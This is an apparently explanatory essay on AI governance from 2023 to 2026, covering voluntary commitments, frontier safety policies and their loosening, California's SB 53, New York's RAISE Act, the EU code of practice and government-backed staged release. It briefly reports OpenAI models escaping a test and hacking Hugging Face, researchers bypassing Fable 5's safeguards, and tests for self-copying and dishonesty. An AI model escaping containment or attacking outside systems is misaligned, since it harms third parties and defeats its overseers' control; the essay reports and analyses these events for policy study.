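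The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having to test it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Unlike the carmakers' braking pledge, the White House commitments had no numerical target, deadline or yearly update naming each company. The AI companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, and the commitments remained in place after President Trump revoked the executive order.

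The companies had also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. That same month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has since published technical reports on how to carry out a frontier safety policy. Schot and Geels would call this network deep because its members can commit their own companies, but narrow because they are all developers.

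### How companies scored on the commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues. They counted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

Wang and colleagues scored companies on their voluntary AI commitments to the White House, and the average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the first group's two extra months explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

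The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%. This is barely a separate finding, because those six are the first seven signatories except Inflection. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%, about the same as several companies that signed later. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so a company's resources may matter more than how early it signs.

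| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publish abilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| Research social risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model parameters | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model parameters because it scores Palantir at 0% in the text and 100% in the results table. With either figure, the average is the lowest of the eight pledges, and at least ten companies scored zero. Some of those companies hardly develop models, and publishing detailed security measures may help someone steal the parameters.

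The high score for marking AI-made content is also misleading. Half of the companies received full scores because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The other half averaged about 84%.

Companies did surprisingly badly on red teaming, given how quickly the practice was spreading. All 16 had described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but only seven had published evidence of testing by their own staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every risk listed in the commitments.

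The scores may understate what companies did, because a company that protected its parameters well but published nothing about it would have scored zero. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show what they changed.

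### From METR's idea to twelve policies

METR, a small evaluator whose staff had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, first proposed frontier safety policies in 2023. Under such a policy, a developer sets its rules before it has a finished model and a launch date.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to move from ASL-2 to the stricter ASL-3, with better defences against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. It left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it didn't yet know what such models would need.

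Anthropic (2026) said it had wanted the policy to put pressure on its own staff and to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. According to the UK government, they promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks.

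METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered three policies in its first edition, in August 2024, and twelve by December 2025. The Seoul deadline probably contributed to the increase, since Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their policies in the month of the French summit, when they were due. Four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories by then, but not every signatory had a policy. METR doesn't list policies from four of the original signatories: Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung but doesn't count them among the twelve.

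### What the twelve policies share

METR looked for nine elements in the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model parameters from theft | 11 |
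| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six policies set conditions for halting both release and development, and only Cohere's sets conditions for neither. The conditions METR counts vary a lot in strength. G42's policy requires it to stop developing a model's abilities further if it can't reach the required level of security, whereas Nvidia's only mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

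The companies also focus on different risks. Most policies with thresholds cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers' wishes. Cohere, which sells to businesses, concentrates on problems such as malware and illegal discrimination.

Most companies describe their thresholds in words, so people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. xAI uses numerical thresholds and will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a description, but a numerical threshold can still be lenient.

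Company leaders usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy decides on releases and can accept whatever risk remains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' policies, found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had complied. A company that adopted every best practice already in its competitors' policies would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

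### How companies revised their promises

All twelve companies said they would update their policies, which was reasonable because the models and tests were changing quickly. Some updates also loosened the companies' promises.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as political propaganda, from the framework, which now covers only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm is measurable, severe, and either sudden or irreversible. It handles persuasion through its rules for users and investigations of misuse.

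The risk levels in OpenAI's old Preparedness Framework described the risk that remained after safeguards, while those in the new one describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. Fortune (2025) therefore made the change sound larger than it was when it reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with safeguards. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

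Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, when it narrowed the range of threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first applied ASL-3.

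Anthropic went much further in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the company's policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and changed protection against theft by foreign governments from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had.

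Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and no company could achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

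Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor quoted an executive questioning unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. It also promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if they cost about the same.

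Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were critical at first but came to see the revision more favourably because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The footnote weakens the charge that Anthropic abandoned a firm promise, but strengthens the complaint that it had let people believe it had made one.

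The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new reports reduce that problem, but Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

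In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks that summer on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model had reached Critical, the framework's highest threshold, for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

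OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the policy probably influenced the decision to pause, though the security incident might have led to one anyway. OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The episode shows that a leading company can stop some training for two weeks on its own, but Anthropic's argument is about pauses long enough for a competitor to take the lead.

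### Why some companies hold out

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, models decisions that depend on what other people do. In a riot, for example, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person does.

Suppose an industry has ten companies, and each will adopt a safety practice once a certain number of the others have. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The company with a threshold of 0 adopts first, then the company with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have adopted.

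If the second company's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first company still adopts, but nobody follows because every other company is waiting for at least two adopters. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the number of adopters falls from ten to one. An outsider might conclude that the changed industry cares far less about safety than the original, although nine of its ten companies are the same.

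A joint signing can get around this. If the first company signs on the same day as the two companies that each need two others, both of those companies have the signatories they need. The company that needs three others can then sign, and so can the rest. The White House and Seoul commitments worked in roughly this way, since no signatory had to go first.

Adoption can also unravel if companies drop a practice when too few others keep it. Suppose that, in the industry where all ten companies adopted, the one with a threshold of 0 drops the practice. The company that needs nine others now has only eight, so it drops the practice too. The company that needs eight then has only seven, and so on until no company keeps the practice. Williams and Freund similarly worry that the many companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's might use its revision as an excuse to weaken their own. Some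 of Anthropic's commitments now apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The model leaves out much that matters in AI. It counts every adopter equally, though OpenAI probably watches Google more closely than Magic, a small start-up. It also treats adoption as a yes-or-no choice, whereas a reluctant company can publish a weak policy. And nobody can observe a company's threshold directly, so it is easy to invent one afterwards that fits what the company did.

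A company's threshold, meaning how many competitors must adopt a practice before it does too, can also change. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, suggest that large customers, investors and insurers make safety part of their requirements. A company that would lose a big contract without a safety policy may adopt one regardless of how many competitors have done so.

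The model assumes that a practice becomes more attractive as more companies adopt it. This fits model cards, because a company without one looks careless once most of its competitors publish them. It fits pauses less well, because a company that continues development while its competitors pause can take their customers.

### Competition law

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk. American competition law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreeing to produce less or release a product later is typical cartel behavior. Companies may still decide separately to slow down.

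Antitrust regulators have some reason to distrust agreements that look public-spirited. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly through an agreement to share patents. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions by more than federal rules were expected to require, but it closed the investigation without taking action.

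A broad exemption for safety agreements would let developers cooperate more freely, but it could also protect agreements that mainly keep smaller competitors out. Guidance from regulators would show companies which kinds of cooperation the government accepts, but it wouldn't stop customers or competitors from suing.

The legal risk is small for model cards and red teaming, which a company can do alone. It is greatest for a joint pause, and pausing is also the step frontier developers are least willing to take alone. A law requiring every developer to take the same precautions would remove the need for a private agreement.

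## Laws take up voluntary practices, 2025 to 2026

A voluntary pledge binds only the companies that sign it, and they can weaken it later. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the European Union, California and New York turned several practices that some AI companies had adopted voluntarily into legal requirements for all the largest developers. Illinois has also passed such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

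### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but gives few details. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts for the European Commission. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act binds them either way. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

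California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

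| Practice | Did companies do it first? | EU code | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Detailed report to the regulator, usually by release | Public report by release; a model card or system card counts | Same as California |
| Risk testing | Yes | State-of-the-art tests before release | Tests that the company's own policy sets out, with a public summary | Same as California |
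| Published safety policy | Yes | Full copy to the regulator; public summary where necessary | Publish it and follow it | Same, but "in detail" |
| Incident reporting | Partly, among themselves | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Outside review | Some companies | Required, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Same as California |

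The EU code requires the most testing. It suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, a week longer than the hypothetical developer Ostrel gave its red team. The company must send the regulator its results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each relevant test. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it writes itself.

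Signatories must also give some outside researchers free access after release, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's partners in the GPT-2 study had less freedom to publish, because OpenAI could refuse permission on safety grounds. Staged release appears in the code only as an example of a precaution a company might take.

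The public may learn more from the American laws. In Europe, companies give the fullest information to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and need to publish summaries only where this helps assess or reduce risks.

### From company documents to legal text

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned a study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more and outsiders can check it. State senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53 to reflect the report's recommendations (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

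Lawmakers justified SB 53 partly by pointing to what companies already did. The bill's opening findings call published safety policies "an industry best practice" that major developers had established voluntarily, but add that some developers disclosed too little. Bommasani and colleagues had concluded three months earlier that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. Both descriptions are plausible, since most leading developers had a policy but disagreed about what it should contain.

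SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's policy must cover. Many were already common in companies' policies, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, protection of model parameters and plans for updates. New York copied most of the list, along with the finding about best practice. It also made a small change that could matter, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, where California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one.

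Some of the same experts worked on both EU and California policy. Anka Reuel helped lead the drafting of the EU code and contributed to the California report. Yoshua Bengio, who also helped lead the EU drafting, reviewed that report. A third, Ziosi, later joined a study of how California is carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how professional standards spread. METR, whose proposal led to the first frontier safety policies, also helped connect the two systems by drawing up requirements for a company's policy from both the EU code and SB 53 (METR, 2025).

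Lawmakers dropped some more demanding proposals. An analysis for the California State Assembly reports that they removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. New York also dropped audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state also cut its maximum fines by 90%.

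Both states therefore kept the practices that leading companies already followed and dropped compulsory audits, which would have given outsiders more power over those companies. This fits Smith and Raven's idea that a practice spreads more easily when it fits the existing rules. It equally fits the simpler explanation that cheaper practices spread more easily, since a published policy costs less than an audit. Incident reporting slightly favours the simpler explanation, because reporting to a government was mostly new but cost little.

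### Penalties for breaking a company's own policy

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the policies they publish, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These laws target decoupling, because it is now illegal for a company to publish one set of rules and work by another.

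Ostrel promised to hold back any model that gave real help with writing malicious software, then released such a model on schedule. If Ostrel were large enough for SB 53 to apply, the release would probably be illegal even though its system card contained no false statements. The attorney general would still have to find out about the violation, so SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report one. The final RAISE Act has no such protection, according to MultiState.

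Ostrel could have avoided the problem by promising less. SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to secretly abandon its safety policy, but the law sets no minimum level of safety. A company may weaken its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

SB 53 may also reward vague promises, because a company that expects disputes over its policy has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards the policy requires for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

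A $1 million fine is small for the companies concerned, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer above the threshold. Fines for several violations could add up, and a court case would bring bad publicity. But a developer that expected to lose more than that from a delay might accept the fine and launch on time, much as carmakers could pay $5,000 for each electric car they failed to sell. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

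### A standard that can rise

Laws take years to pass, and a test that a law describes exactly may soon be out of date. The EU code deals with this by referring to standards that change. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as the best at any given time. The "state of the art" is a higher standard, defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". Signatories must at least match it when they test their models and work out how harm could occur.

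Suppose every developer tests for biological risk with written questions, and a university then shows that laboratory trials reveal dangers the questions miss. Written questions would remain best practice until developers changed their minds, but laboratory trials could become the state of the art as soon as other experts confirmed the result, even if no developer used them.

The difference matters most when companies drop safety practices. If the leading developers all abandoned a slow test, they could lower best practice, but the research supporting the test would still exist. SB 53 relies on best practice, the weaker standard, since it requires developers to describe how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". If the whole industry dropped a practice, expectations in California could therefore fall too.

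Neither the AI Act nor the code sets out how to resolve competing claims about the state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) proposes three criteria for deciding whether a method qualifies. Developers must be able to use the method, its benefits must justify the burden, and outsiders must be able to check the evidence. Under the proposal, anyone could submit a method, and the AI Office would assess it and keep a register of the current standard. The laboratory trials might fail the second criterion, since Anthropic found such trials too slow.

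The AI Office would need enough experts to judge these claims. The people who led the drafting called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also suggested updating the code about every two years.

### Who signed the EU code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and said the copyright provisions went too far.

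Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. A company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act if it offers its models in Europe, so refusing has less effect than staying out of the White House commitments did. CSET suggests that the code could indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers around the world.

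Mistral's signature of the code shows what a legal duty can add to a pledge. Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety policy, but METR's December 2025 list did not include one. The code requires Mistral to write a policy for any model advanced enough to fall under the safety chapter, and to give the AI Office full access to the policy within five business days of approving it.

### Protecting a practice or freezing it

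Supporters of these laws can point out that voluntary practice was uneven. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that several companies had released no safety policy and that many model cards left out safety tests. A law can also stop the unravelling that Granovetter's model predicts, because it requires each company to keep the practice whatever its competitors do.

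The main objection is that lawmakers may lock in a weak version of a practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the incident, which Wiener considers a mistake. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it if someone dies or is injured. If the only harm is financial, the damage generally has to exceed $1 billion. The EU code would probably have covered a similar incident, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt.

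Bommasani and colleagues had warned that early policy choices can shape later ones for a long time. New York's experience supports this. The state replaced much of its own bill with California's text, so a compromise made in California also became the rule in New York.

Lawmakers can still improve a law after it fails. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Briscoe and Safford's findings suggest that such a reversal may win over others. But SB 53 has no quick way to add new duties. From 2027 a state department must recommend changes every year to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, and only the legislature can adopt them.

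Critics also worry that such laws favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. The American laws avoid much of this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties. The EU code lets smaller companies provide less detail, but the AI Act's threshold for the most advanced models is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's. The code's lead drafters wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

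Large firms may gain more from influencing the rules than from the cost of compliance. What they accept becomes best practice, and signatories of the EU code meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, so it is important that outside researchers have a say in what counts as the state of the art.

So far, the laws do more to keep a practice in place than to keep it rigorous. A large developer can't delete its safety policy, but in California it can still rewrite the policy until it requires very little. The EU code protects better against this, provided the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its methods are out of date.

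### Enforcement and the contest over state laws

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems include some that screen job applicants. The delay does not cover the duties behind the code, but it shows that lawmakers, like companies, can back away from safety commitments.

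The attack on Hugging Face led state prosecutors in the United States to put pressure on OpenAI. Several attorneys general wrote to the company on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), and California sued it on 15 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Prosecutors can also bring such claims under older consumer protection laws, so the case is not necessarily a test of SB 53. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a fine under the new rules for frontier models.

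State laws also face opposition in Washington from those who argue that companies can't follow different rules in every state. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. His executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. New York's decision to copy California weakens the complaint about conflicting rules, at least for frontier developers.

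Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
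| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harm by their models |

The state laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their own rules, whereas these proposals would let the government overrule a company's decision to release a model. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly models' abilities grow. Only one Republican has backed it, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

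## Staged release returns with government backing, 2026

The American government began taking part in release decisions before Congress had passed any of these proposals. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software flaws. By July the government had made Anthropic withdraw two later models and had persuaded OpenAI to delay the wide release of another. These decisions revived staged release, which had failed to become a norm after GPT-2 in 2019.

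### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could understand and change complex software well enough to find its weak points. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker who learns of such a flaw before the software's makers do can use it while no fix exists.

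Anthropic therefore offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. They used the model to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software.

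GPT-2's staged release had annoyed many researchers, but at least one independent programmer was more receptive to this one. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the maker privately and wait before publishing it. Howard compared GPT-2 to such a flaw in 2019, but the comparison suits Mythos much better. Holding back GPT-2 gave people time to discuss fake text, though they had no way to fix the problem. Glasswing partners can use the delay to fix software flaws, and those fixes will remain in place when a rival's model arrives.

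Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Checking, reporting and fixing the flaws had become the slow part of the work.

The value of a head start depends on how fast that happens. Suppose maintainers fix 5% of the remaining flaws each week. Of 10,000 flaws, the number left after *t* weeks is

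10,000 × 0.95^*t*

At this invented rate, about 8,000 known flaws would remain after 30 days, 2,600 after six months and 700 after a year. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A head start of that length would leave time to fix most of the flaws, compared with only a fifth in a month.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump began his term by removing constraints on AI companies. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that his White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, and described Mythos as a turning point.

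An early draft of the resulting order gave the government 90 days to examine a model. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

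1. The government develops a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
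4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The order says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can skip the whole process.

The government's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. A developer that finished a model on 1 September and followed every step might give it to partners on 1 October and to everyone else some weeks later. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised companies to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. If companies do that routinely, the review will become part of how they work, even without a legal duty.

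The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The order makes more sense as a plan for defending against hacking than as a general safety review. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

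### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models a week later, on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked or limited its help with risky tasks. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted partners.

The timing is awkward for Anthropic, which had written on 2 June that making Mythos-level abilities generally available would require very strong safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. It may have finished those safeguards within the week, or settled for cruder ones that also blocked some legitimate work.

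On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from reaching other countries, to bar foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. It probably had no quick way to check the nationality of millions of users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and told other developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

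The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). None of the six red-team exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had led a company to withhold a model. Amazon's red-team finding led to two models being taken off the market within days of their launch, but the government made that decision and Anthropic had no choice.

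The government ended the controls in stages, first approving Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to a notice in Claude's instructions that Willison (2026) published. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes changes to the safeguards and shows that Glasswing partners abroad still had to wait for Mythos 5. The delay weakened the Glasswing programme, which Anthropic had just extended to more than 15 countries, because attackers can exploit the same flaw in any of them.

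Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* quotes a statement in which Anthropic concluded that the industry needs a consistent way to assess and fix such bypasses. Determined attackers have got past the safeguards of every leading model in public competitions, so a government that withdrew a model after any successful attack would leave no leading model on sale. Governments need a way to distinguish a bypass that produces one forbidden paragraph from one that gives a criminal a working hacking tool.

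### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but that day it launched the model only for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it had done so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised general availability as soon as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

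The GPT-5.6 release passes the decisions test more clearly than most past AI safety practices, because OpenAI said publicly which plan it had given up. With GPT-2, nobody outside the company knew what finding would have stopped the next stage of release. The GPT-5.6 episode doesn't show that twelve days of restricted use made anyone safer.

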